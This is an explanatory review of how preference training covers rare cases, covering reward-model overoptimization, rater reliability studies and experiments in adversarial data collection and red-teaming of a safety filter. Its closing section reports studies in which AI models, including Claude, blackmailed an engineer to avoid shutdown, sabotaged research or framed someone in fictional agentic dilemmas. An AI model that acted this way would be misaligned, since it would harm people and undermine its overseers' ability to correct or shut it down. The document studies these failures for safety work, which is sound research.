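Aouad and colleagues, again using a simulated rater, tested how the gain grows as the total number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in most of the tests, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for the square-root formula.

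### Coverage in preference training

Some methods train the chatbot without a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses a fixed set of comparisons and makes each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Researchers call such methods offline because the chatbot writes no new answers during training. In online methods, the chatbot writes new answers as it trains, and a reward model scores them.

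*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods need wider coverage. Its main counterexample has only three possible answers. Suppose a chatbot starts by giving answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, so raters compare only A and B. Their preferences imply that the ideal chatbot would give A 75% of the time and B 25%, a ratio of three to one. DPO fits only this ratio, so a chatbot that gives A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60% fits the comparisons just as well, even though nobody has judged C. The paper also shows that some probability can move to C even under the stronger assumption that the method gets the absolute scores of A and B nearly right.

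An online method would correct this. As soon as the chatbot wrote C, it would receive an enormous penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour, because C had a starting probability of zero. Even if the reward model overrated C, the penalty would outweigh the score, as long as the reward model's scores have an upper limit.

Song and colleagues express coverage as the largest ratio between the probability that a trained chatbot gives to an answer and the probability that the starting chatbot gave to it. Offline methods need a limit on this ratio for every chatbot that training could produce. In practice, that means every possible answer needs a reasonable starting probability. Online methods need the limit only for chatbots within a certain KL divergence of the start. In both cases, the guaranteed gap to the best chatbot is proportional to

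coverage ratio × √(average squared error of the scores)

The online guarantee is never worse, but it can still be weak, because the ratio can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. Both guarantees also apply to an average over prompts, so they offer little assurance about rare requests such as the beekeeper's.

To test the idea, Song and colleagues had the chatbot write new answers during DPO and applied the penalty to them, without collecting new labels. When the larger of two models summarised online posts, this raised the share of its summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary from 44.4% to 50.5%, and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

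Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that offline training can also lead to the overoptimization Gao and colleagues described, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

### Prompts outside the reward model's data

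In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with prompts when they trained chatbots of 8 and 14 billion parameters at NVIDIA. They trained their reward model on 82,000 comparisons, about 36,000 of them from the NVIDIA campaign described earlier. When they then trained the chatbots on prompts unlike those in the reward model's data, its misleading scores often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

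They responded by using only prompts from the reward model's own data and removing those about mathematics and competitive programming, where automatic checks give more reliable scores. In early experiments, keeping the mathematics prompts had lowered results on a mathematics competition test by 2%. The paper gives no figures for how often training collapsed or how unusual the prompts had to be, so its account is based on engineering experience more than measurement.

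This remedy also has a drawback. If developers train the chatbot only on prompts like those in the reward model's training data, it gets no practice on the kinds of prompts that the rating campaign missed.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adapt to specific needs. Language models wrote four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 requests. For each answer, a language model then wrote a more specific request that only this answer suited. For example, one request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation of it for teenagers at a safety workshop.

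Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The highest accuracy was 70% for choosing the more suitable of two answers, where guessing would give 50%, and 49% for picking the right answer out of four, where guessing would give 25%. The model that did best at choosing between two answers ranked all four answers the same way across three wordings of a request only 58% of the time.

These figures show that a reward model can score well in general and still judge a particular user's needs poorly. They don't directly measure coverage gaps, because Zhou and Li didn't check whether each reward model had been trained on similar requests. Language models wrote all the material. Zhou and Li also didn't test whether chatbots trained with the weaker reward models behaved worse.

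### How far generalisation reaches

Models often generalise well to cases without labels. None of the 128 prompts on which Aouad and colleagues measured their gains were in the reward models' training data. In the Nemotron-Cascade work, training on human preferences improved results in mathematics and programming even though the training included no prompts on either subject. The researchers think this was partly because answers became shorter and less repetitive.

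Good and bad generalisation can come from the same mechanism. Song and colleagues give an example in which one answer's features lie exactly halfway between those of two others. If a model's scores are a weighted sum of the features, and raters prefer the middle answer to the first, the model will score the third higher still. Training can therefore make the best answer more likely even if no rater has seen it. A reward model trained on raters' preference for 200 words over 100 may extend the pattern to 300 words, but also to 3,000. Unwanted habits can spread too, as in the goblin case in the case reports.

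Larger reward models are more robust. Gao and colleagues found that β, the constant that governs the fall in true scores, shrank steadily as reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Wang, Lee and colleagues compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The chatbot trained with the smallest gained points mainly by writing longer answers, but answer length was much more stable with the largest. Training with the largest was also stable without several precautions that the smallest needed.

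A larger model may also have learned more before it is trained on comparisons. In the food example, size alone can't determine whether raters chose answers for their safety or their citations. But if a language model has read about botulism, that knowledge can lead it to favour safety even if the labels fit both explanations. Developers can try to strengthen this kind of generalisation, for instance by training the model on reasons instead of cases.

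RMGAP gives some reason to doubt that greater size helps much. A language model with 235 billion parameters chose the better of two answers only 3 percentage points more often than the best small model that also judged by generating text. Greater size also doesn't correct the raters' own mistakes, and a reward model that predicts raters more accurately may reproduce those mistakes more faithfully.

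To test this directly, researchers could take a large set of comparisons and remove every one about certain kinds of request, such as food safety or Polish programming questions. They would then train reward models of several sizes, with several random seeds each, on the full and the reduced data. Experts would judge the answer that each reward model ranks highest out of n, as n increases. If the two versions did equally well on the removed kinds even at large n, missing labels would matter little for requests like these. If the gap between them widened with n, or stayed the same as the models grew, developers would have to find and label such cases themselves. The result might still not hold for stranger requests, because researchers can remove only the kinds they think of.

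## Studies of raters: what people notice, overlook and fail to imagine

### Who rates, and what companies tell them

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgments of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the test used to screen them, in which candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers. OpenAI favoured those who agreed with its own researchers at least three-quarters of the time. Such a test screens out careless raters, but it also favours people who notice the same things as the researchers, so it is a poor way to find people who would spot what they miss.

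Early in the project, raters also judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. Raters then answered narrower questions, such as whether a text was violent or gave harmful advice. They also skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. More than 96% of the data was in English.

OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. For the tenant with the broken boiler, raters would probably have preferred the letter with the false date under the first rule and the question about that date under the second. OpenAI knew of this mismatch and left the harder design decisions to later work.

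Some later campaigns recruited more people and required more expertise. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used raters from 77 countries and regions. They required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for coding, and fluency for tasks in other languages. Raters could search the web but not use language models. Agreement between raters was high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, but the team calculated this after removing outlying ratings and the most disputed pairs.

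Raters' judgments may also depend on which company supplies them. Raters from Scale AI, who handled general, science and coding prompts, mostly gave clear verdicts. Raters from Translated, who handled multilingual prompts, more often called the two answers nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

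Instructions can prevent raters from using their expertise. *Modeling human preference*, by Toloka, a company that sells data labelling, describes a campaign in which raters skipped any task that would take over 30 minutes or needed university-level knowledge of a field. NVIDIA's raters had to skip medical questions no matter how well qualified they were.

For most commercial models, outsiders can't check any of this. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on openness, including whether they disclose their instructions to data workers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index had also changed its criteria and added companies. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

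In August 2025, OpenAI compared how members of the public ranked answers with how a language model ranked them when told to apply the company's written specification. The rankings largely agreed. However, OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted the specification, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the specification itself.

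In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with the criteria behind people's choices. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that the method had not used. Recorded criteria could also help show what raters overlooked. For example, if nobody's criteria for an answer about garlic oil mention food poisoning, a developer has reason to ask a food scientist.

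### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Most raters judge the examples a company gives them. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, instead paid people to look for errors in two programs that checked web pages for advertisers, one for hate speech and one for adult content.

Ordinary checks find such errors slowly. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and a program classifies 95% of pages correctly. A person who checks 20,000 pages will then find one hateful page that the program missed and about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

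The first version of the game failed in several ways. Workers on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk submitted web addresses and waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had fooled the program. After the researchers added instant verdicts, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the program had flagged, because these were easy to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the program was wrong.

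In the final version, the researchers split the task in two, so that some players looked only for offensive pages that the program passed as harmless. Players earned a cent for every five pages and a bonus of up to 50 cents for a confirmed error. The bonus grew with the program's confidence in its wrong answer. Trusted judges checked the submissions.

The researchers compared this with the usual quality check. They grouped pages by the program's confidence, drew the same number at random from each group, and had student interns inspect them. This method finds more errors than a purely random sample because it includes more pages the program is unsure about. For hate speech, the interns found errors in 9% of pages, while 27% of the players' submissions were errors. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. The interns mostly found borderline cases, but in a quarter of the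 errors that players found, the program was completely confident that an offensive page was harmless.

Attenberg and colleagues then checked whether the players' pages were just unrelated oddities. They trained a new program on some of the pages, and it classified the rest well, so the pages had something in common. But a program trained on either the players' or the interns' errors did poorly on the other group's. The two methods had therefore found different weaknesses, and a developer who used only one would have missed many of the errors that the other found.

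These percentages don't show how often the programs failed on the web as a whole, because players chose what to submit. The comparison also leaves out the time players spent searching, and a player may have looked at many pages before submitting one. More importantly, the researchers had already chosen the category of harm. Players found kinds of hate speech that the designers had overlooked, but nobody asked them to think of a new category. They could also search the web for existing pages, which is easier than inventing a request that no one has made.

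*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a similar public challenge in 2020 that rewarded participants for finding photographs that image classifiers labelled wrongly. The organisers wanted ambiguous real-world images, which ordinary test sets tend to lack. For language models, researchers have run randomized trials in which some people write ordinary examples and others try to make the model fail.

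### Different people flag and ask different things

OpenAI wanted InstructGPT's raters to be sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but for legal reasons it couldn't hire by demographic group. Instead, it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

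PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers about 8,000 conversations between some 1,500 participants from 75 countries and 21 language models. The participants scored the answers and completed a survey about their backgrounds and preferences. The topics they raised varied with age and gender, so recruiting different people can change which prompts a campaign collects as well as how people judge the answers. But the researchers asked for some conversations about values or controversial subjects, so the topics aren't a sample of everyday use.

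Differences between raters also matter in content moderation. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023) argues that combining raters with different views can reduce bias in deciding which social media posts are political. This remedy applies to posts that someone has already selected for rating.

Raters may also disagree because they understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each rater may apply the same meaning every time, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. A developer who mistakes this for a clash of values might build a separate chatbot for each group when a clearer question would be enough.

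### Unstable answers

People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items in PRISM that the same person had scored. In 136 of those pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. On three occasions, one participant saw a model answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100.

In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers judged that in 25 of these, the content gave people no real basis for a preference, as with the greeting. In 14 others, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

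The researchers also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

These swings affected the overall verdicts because the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters therefore reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

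The more consistent raters aren't necessarily right. On a scale that stops at 100, someone who rates nearly everything above 90 can't be very inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale. Removing inconsistent raters could then also remove people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering produces a better reward model. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a company can't easily get more consistent ratings by recruiting from different groups.

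Doubtful labels can also explain why a reward model departs from its training data. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model trained on comparisons published by Anthropic. In 26% of the pairs, it gave a higher score to the answer that the rater had rejected. They used GPT-4 Turbo as a separate judge. It agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model's scores had matched their choices both before and after training on these comparisons, but on only 34% of the pairs where the scores had contradicted their choices both times. Revel and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous or noisy labels, though the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may also share a bias.

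A developer can detect unstable answers, but not unimagined cases, by repeating questions that raters have already seen. When a rare case does reach a rater, the answer may also be unstable, because people are more likely to make up an opinion on the spot about something they have never considered. A single rating of such a case is therefore unreliable, even though it may be all the reward model has to learn from.

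### Prompts from raters and prompts from users

A campaign could rely on raters for its prompts if they wrote the same kinds of requests as users. Two large collections of real conversations allow a partial comparison. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where people try out and compare models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a similar number from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations.

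The table combines their figures. A token is a word or part of a word. The last column shows how many user messages OpenAI's automatic filter flagged as sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Average tokens per prompt | Average turns | Languages | Messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Crowdworkers | 19 | 2.3 | 1 | not given |
| Open Assistant | Crowd contributors | 33 | 2.3 | 11 | 0.5% |
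| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users of a comparison site | 70 | 2.0 | 65 | 3.1% |
| WildChat | Users of free ChatGPT | 296 | 2.5 | 68 | 6.1% |

The clearest differences are in language and unsafe content. Raters almost never wrote messages that the filter flags, while users regularly did, and nearly nine in ten of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual. The number of turns hardly differs, except in Dolly, which contains only single exchanges. The language counts depend on the method. Zhao and colleagues counted only languages with more than 100 prompts, whereas Zheng and colleagues counted 154 languages in their own collection.

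Prompt length is a less reliable difference. A few very long messages raise WildChat's average. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors wrote longer prompts than its customers did, with a median of 324 tokens against 67, at least partly because OpenAI asked for some prompts with several worked examples. Length also varies with the product. *Search Arena* (2025) found that prompts to chatbots with web search were about a tenth as long as those in a later version of WildChat.

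Topics are harder to compare, but the available evidence suggests gaps between tests and real use. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared real requests with the tasks in academic tests and found that users often asked for help with design and planning, which the tests largely left out. Test questions also tend to be simpler than the harder requests users make. The 80 questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test, average 92 tokens, while the 1,024 real requests in WildBench average 499. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a language model rated the complexity of the real requests at 4.3 out of 5, against 3.9 for the test questions.

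To measure coverage directly, Zhao and colleagues trained copies of a small language model on different collections and tested how well each copy predicted the opening prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant's prompts better than any copy except the one trained on Open Assistant, and came close to the best on Dolly's. So WildChat seems to contain most of what those two collections contain. But WildChat is much larger, which could account for some of its advantage, and the average over all prompts barely reflects the rare ones.

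The users in these collections are not typical of everyone either. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) notes that people on the LMSYS site were testing models, often with deliberately difficult or explicit prompts. WildChat probably attracted people interested in technology, according to *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026). Most questions on the LMSYS site concerned coding and software, but in a sample of English conversations from WildChat, 62% asked for help with writing and only 7% for code. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of publicly shared conversations, covers 95 languages, and its conversations average 4.6 turns, about twice as many as in most of the older collections. A campaign that draws its prompts from only one of these sites will lack the kinds of prompts that site lacks.

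### How far better panels can go

Hiring more expert raters helps with cases like garlic oil, where the fault is visible to anyone who knows about botulism. The theory of sampling also shows where this help runs out. Suppose a campaign has n random prompts, a kind of request has frequency p, and raters notice the fault in a bad answer with probability q each time. The chance that they notice it at least once is about

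1 − e^(−npq)

Since n and q appear only as a product, making raters ten times as likely to notice a fault helps exactly as much as showing them ten times as many prompts, although q can't rise above 1.

Suppose a request makes up one in 10,000 prompts, and raters review a sample of 50,000. Raters who notice the model's fault one time in ten have a 39% chance of catching it at least once, while raters who always notice it have a 99% chance. For a one-in-a-million request, the same improvement raises the chance only from 0.5% to 4.9%, because 95% of samples of that size never include the request. Expertise therefore helps mainly with requests that are common enough to appear in the sample.

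If five raters each have an independent one-in-ten chance of knowing about botulism, the chance that at least one knows is 41%. But the chance that three or more know, enough to win a majority vote, is under 1%. A company that wants to benefit from its raters' varied knowledge must therefore pay attention to lone objections.

NVIDIA's cleaning rules would often discard such an objection. If four raters mildly prefer a well-written answer that recommends storing garlic oil in the kitchen cupboard, and the fifth strongly prefers the one that recommends the fridge, the team drops the fifth rating as an outlier. If both answers recommend the cupboard, the knowledgeable rater should mark both invalid. A single such mark removes the pair, so the reward model learns nothing about garlic oil from it. Sending these pairs to a specialist would keep the information at little cost, but the developer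 would still have to act on it. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite expert testers' doubts.

Raters cannot judge a situation they never see, but they may supply some rare situations themselves if they also write the prompts. A panel with a Polish beekeeper on it might well produce the beekeeper's request. Existing campaigns have made little use of this. Anthropic's collection contains nearly 339,000 conversations from only 143 people, or about 2,400 each, and people who write that many run out of problems from their own lives. Users of the LMSYS site averaged fewer than five conversations each.

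A company can't recruit people from every background, though, and it doesn't know in advance whose problems will matter. Real conversations include requests from people it didn't think to recruit, but only requests they have already made. NVIDIA's coding prompts came from a collection that ended in April 2023, more than a year before its raters began work, so they include no questions about programming tools released after that April.

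## Experiments on asking people to make the model fail

Raters who can write any prompt mostly write requests that the model already handles. In adversarial data collection, the developer instead asks people to try to make the model fail as they interact with it, and then trains on the examples they write.

Retraining a model on the failures people find would achieve little if it fixed only those failures. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1,000 equally common kinds of request, and testers find 50 of them. If retraining fixes only those 50, the failure rate falls by 5%. If each fix also corrects ten related kinds that nobody found, the rate falls by 55%. To see how much retraining helps with other failures, researchers have tested the retrained models on cases from other sources.

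### One round, then another

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known version with several rounds, in *Adversarial NLI*. They credit earlier projects with the idea, including one that made a safety filter for chatbots harder to fool. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model must decide from a short passage whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

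One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker who had to write a definitely correct statement wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model answered "neither". The worker suggested a reason for the mistake and earned a bonus after two other workers confirmed that the statement was correct. If the model had answered correctly, the worker would have tried again, up to ten times.

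Other people need to check the examples because a model's answer can differ from the writer's when the writer is wrong. But this check can also remove good examples. If a writer who knows about botulism gets a chatbot to recommend storing garlic oil in a kitchen cupboard, checkers who don't know about the danger may reject the example.

After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the collected examples, including those the old model had got right, and workers then tried to make the new model fail. Three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. In the first round, 18.3% of the workers' statements caused confirmed model errors, compared with 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The new examples don't fully account for the drop, because the researchers also replaced Google's BERT with a stronger model, Facebook's RoBERTa, after the first round.

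Fixing the errors from the first two rounds did little to help BERT with the errors that people found in the third. With standard training, BERT got 28.8% of the third round's test examples right, below the 33% expected from guessing. Adding the data from the first two rounds raised this only to 33.4%, while adding the third round's own training data raised it to 46.1%. This was a hard test because the third-round writers were looking for weaknesses that had survived the first two rounds, and many of their passages came from new sources such as news and fiction.

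When Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with adversarial examples, keeping the total the same, the model's accuracy on the first round's examples rose from 48% to 73%. Its accuracy on two older tests stayed almost the same.

### A randomized comparison

These results don't show what the same workers would have produced without a model to fool. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized study of this question. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and involved 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions.

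Each writer saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about them and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned writers to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All writers earned 75 cents per passage. Those in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, so their pay doubled if it got all five wrong.

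Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions. If at least a fifth of a writer's checked questions were faulty, the researchers discarded everything that person had written.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers built three training sets with the same number of questions about each passage. The first contained the questions that had fooled the model, and their number determined how many went into the other two. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same group had written, including those that had not fooled the model. The third was a random sample of questions from the group that had no model. For BERT, each set contained about 11,300 questions.

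The table shows RoBERTa's exact match scores after training on each set. Exact match is the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is the same as the reference answer.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same writers | Trained on questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
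| DROP (often needs arithmetic) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Biomedicine | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| News | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| School textbooks | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| Trivia | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

RoBERTa scored 6.2 to 9.3 points higher on three adversarial test sets from earlier work when it was trained on the questions that had fooled BERT than when it was trained on ordinary questions. On 12 test sets from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. When the researchers trained BERT, ordinary questions led to significantly higher scores on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six. The main exception was DROP, which its creators had also collected adversarially.

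The bonus seems to have changed what people asked about. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the writers noticed BERT was good at dates and asked about them less. A model trained only on questions that fooled BERT therefore sees fewer questions about dates, which are common in other tests. Writers also learned to ask for odd things, such as the number one digit smaller than the largest number in the passage.

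This may also explain why the random selection worked better than the successful questions alone. Failed attempts to fool a model look more like ordinary questions, so keeping them makes the data less lopsided. A developer who pays for adversarial writing should therefore keep the attempts the model handled well. Combining the questions with 23,100 older ones also helped. The random adversarial selection then came within three points of ordinary questions on news, textbooks and trivia, and beat them on biomedicine.

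Random assignment makes this strong evidence about a single round against a fixed model, but it is weaker evidence about edge cases. Most of the 12 test sets contain fairly ordinary questions about unfamiliar subjects, and their average scores barely reflect rare cases.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. Running twenty rounds on thousands of passages would have cost too much, so they used only ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever and the life of the physicist Michael Faraday. Workers wrote statements that either followed from a paragraph or did not.

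One group of workers wrote statements without a model. A second group tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and about 7,000 of its 11,000 statements passed the checks. Eight researchers, also working without a model, wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs for the test.

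Ordinary statements produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds, but adversarial statements produced better ones after that. By the twentieth round, the model trained on the third group's statements was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. People were 93.2% accurate. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues calculate that they were still better value.

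The third group's statements were longer and more varied, and they contained fewer accidental clues to the label. A model that saw only a statement, without its paragraph, guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time for ordinary statements and 69.7% of the time for the third group's.

This does not necessarily contradict the randomized study, because the two teams tested different things. Kaushik and colleagues looked for gains on new subjects, while Wallace and colleagues mainly tested new statements about familiar paragraphs. When Wallace's team also tried two outside test sets, the models from all three groups did about equally well, and no better than the starting model. Neither study found a general improvement on unfamiliar material, and only the randomized study found a loss.

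The 20-round experiment also collected more data per passage, ending with about 700 statements for each paragraph, compared with about three questions per passage in the randomized study. A few examples from writers who prefer tricky questions will leave out much of the ordinary material, but hundreds of examples are enough for even people who are trying to be difficult to cover most of what a paragraph contains. The early lead of the ordinary statements fits this explanation.

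Retraining the model after each round probably helped too, because a trick that worked in one round might fail in the next, and writers then had to think of another. But retraining can't be the whole explanation, since the group working against an unchanging model also produced significantly better data than the group without a model. Researchers could separate these causes by running many rounds on thousands of passages and testing the results on other subjects.

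### Training away a rare, serious failure

In these studies, all errors were equally bad. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether the same approach could eliminate a failure that must never happen. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for such a failure. One language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and a second model, the filter, had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt. They counted each injury the filter missed as a catastrophe.

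The researchers trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote excerpts that contained an injury but that the filter scored as safe. The language model GPT-3 then reworded these. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower that score. The researchers retrained the filter after each type of attack.

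Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original filter and 26 minutes to find one in the final filter. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 44 is a rough estimate, with a 95% range of 31 to 67 minutes. Training on one type of attack also gave some protection against the others.

Failures became harder to find, but not very hard. At these rates, a thousand people using the tool for an hour would find about 2,300 failures instead of 4,600. Excerpts that got past the final filter also got past earlier versions nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures predated the retraining.

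The remaining failures seemed milder. The worst of ten excerpts that fooled the original filter revealed that a character had lost a hand. The worst of ten that fooled the final filter showed a dead woman meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies that he had died too. But only one researcher rated these small samples. The final filter was safer against people who searched as the contractors did, but members of the research team who attacked it found worse failures than the contractors had, including direct injuries, partly because they searched in different ways.

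Ziegler and colleagues also tested each version of the filter on 100,033 random excerpts, 2,447 of which contained injuries. The original and final filters each missed two of these. The researchers had set the filter so strictly that it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. With only two misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a fairly large improvement might not have shown up. Because random testing was no longer precise enough to measure progress, the researchers also timed the attackers.

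### Robots and computer-written failures

All of these experiments used models that are small and outdated by 2026 standards, and most of those models only assigned labels or picked out answers from a text. Newer work has extended the approach to robots and to failure cases written by language models.

In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), Huang, Liao and colleagues taught a robot arm to put fruit on a plate. The robot learned from demonstrations in which a person steered it by remote control. In the adversarial demonstrations, a second person moved the fruit just before the robot grasped it, or changed the instruction halfway through. The first person then had to recover, and the robot learned from the recovery.

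The researchers recorded 80 adversarial demonstrations and 120 ordinary ones, and the two sets had roughly the same amount of footage. Averaged over calm and disturbed conditions, a robot trained on all the ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 24% of attempts. A robot trained on only a fifth of the adversarial footage succeeded in 65%, and one trained on all of it succeeded in 89%.

Many of these tests repeated the disturbances from training, and the researchers ran each task only ten times. The ordinary demonstrations also kept the fruit near the centre of a table of fixed height. Varying the fruit's starting position might have produced much of the gain without a second person.

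Some results concern situations that nobody had demonstrated. Huang and colleagues left out all demonstrations of placing a kiwi. At normal table height, both robots could still place a kiwi that lay near the centre, but only the robot with adversarial training could place one that lay elsewhere. That robot also completed 55% of attempts with one camera switched off, while the other completed none. The researchers think the disturbances helped because they showed the robot objects from many more angles, with some objects partly hidden.

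In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied which failures are most worth training on. A language model wrote the examples, so the study is about how to select failures rather than how well people imagine them. The program kept examples that fooled a small RoBERTa model and whose labels three other language models agreed on. It grouped similar failures, such as mistakes about negation or numbers, and gradually learned which groups improved the model most.

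On MultiNLI, a test with many genres of text, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 72.0%, but training on the computer-written failures without the checks and the learned selection already gave 70.0%. On two other tests, the checks and selection added about one point and about two points, respectively. Training on 685,000 computer-written examples that did not target this model's weaknesses raised its MultiNLI accuracy to only 57.6%.

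The comparisons within this study are more informative than its absolute scores. It reports a score of 75% for RoBERTa on *Adversarial NLI* before any new training, but Nie and colleagues measured 31% for a larger version with more standard training, so the two teams can't have scored the test in the same way.

### Training on the test's own cases

Anthropic faced the problem of transfer in its own products. In 2025 it reported that AI models from several companies, including its own Claude models, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that worked with a company's email learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and some models blackmailed the engineer.

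Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in what safety training covered. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model acted as an agent with tools such as email. They believe that where safety training is sparse, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

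The obvious fix was to train the model on more dilemmas of the same kind. The team used Claude to generate them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. They measured how often the retrained model misbehaved in test scenarios where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
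|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Even 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in nearly the same situation barely helped until the answers also gave reasons. The team also tried using the reward model from Claude's normal training to pick the best transcripts, but the results were worse than 15%. They think this reward model was bad at evaluating how an agent should behave in such dilemmas, so its own coverage gap hindered the attempt to fix the same gap in Claude.

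More importantly, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result of those compared. In its training, a user might ask how to handle a copyright dispute and Claude would explain the considerations on each side, but the AI itself never faced a dilemma.

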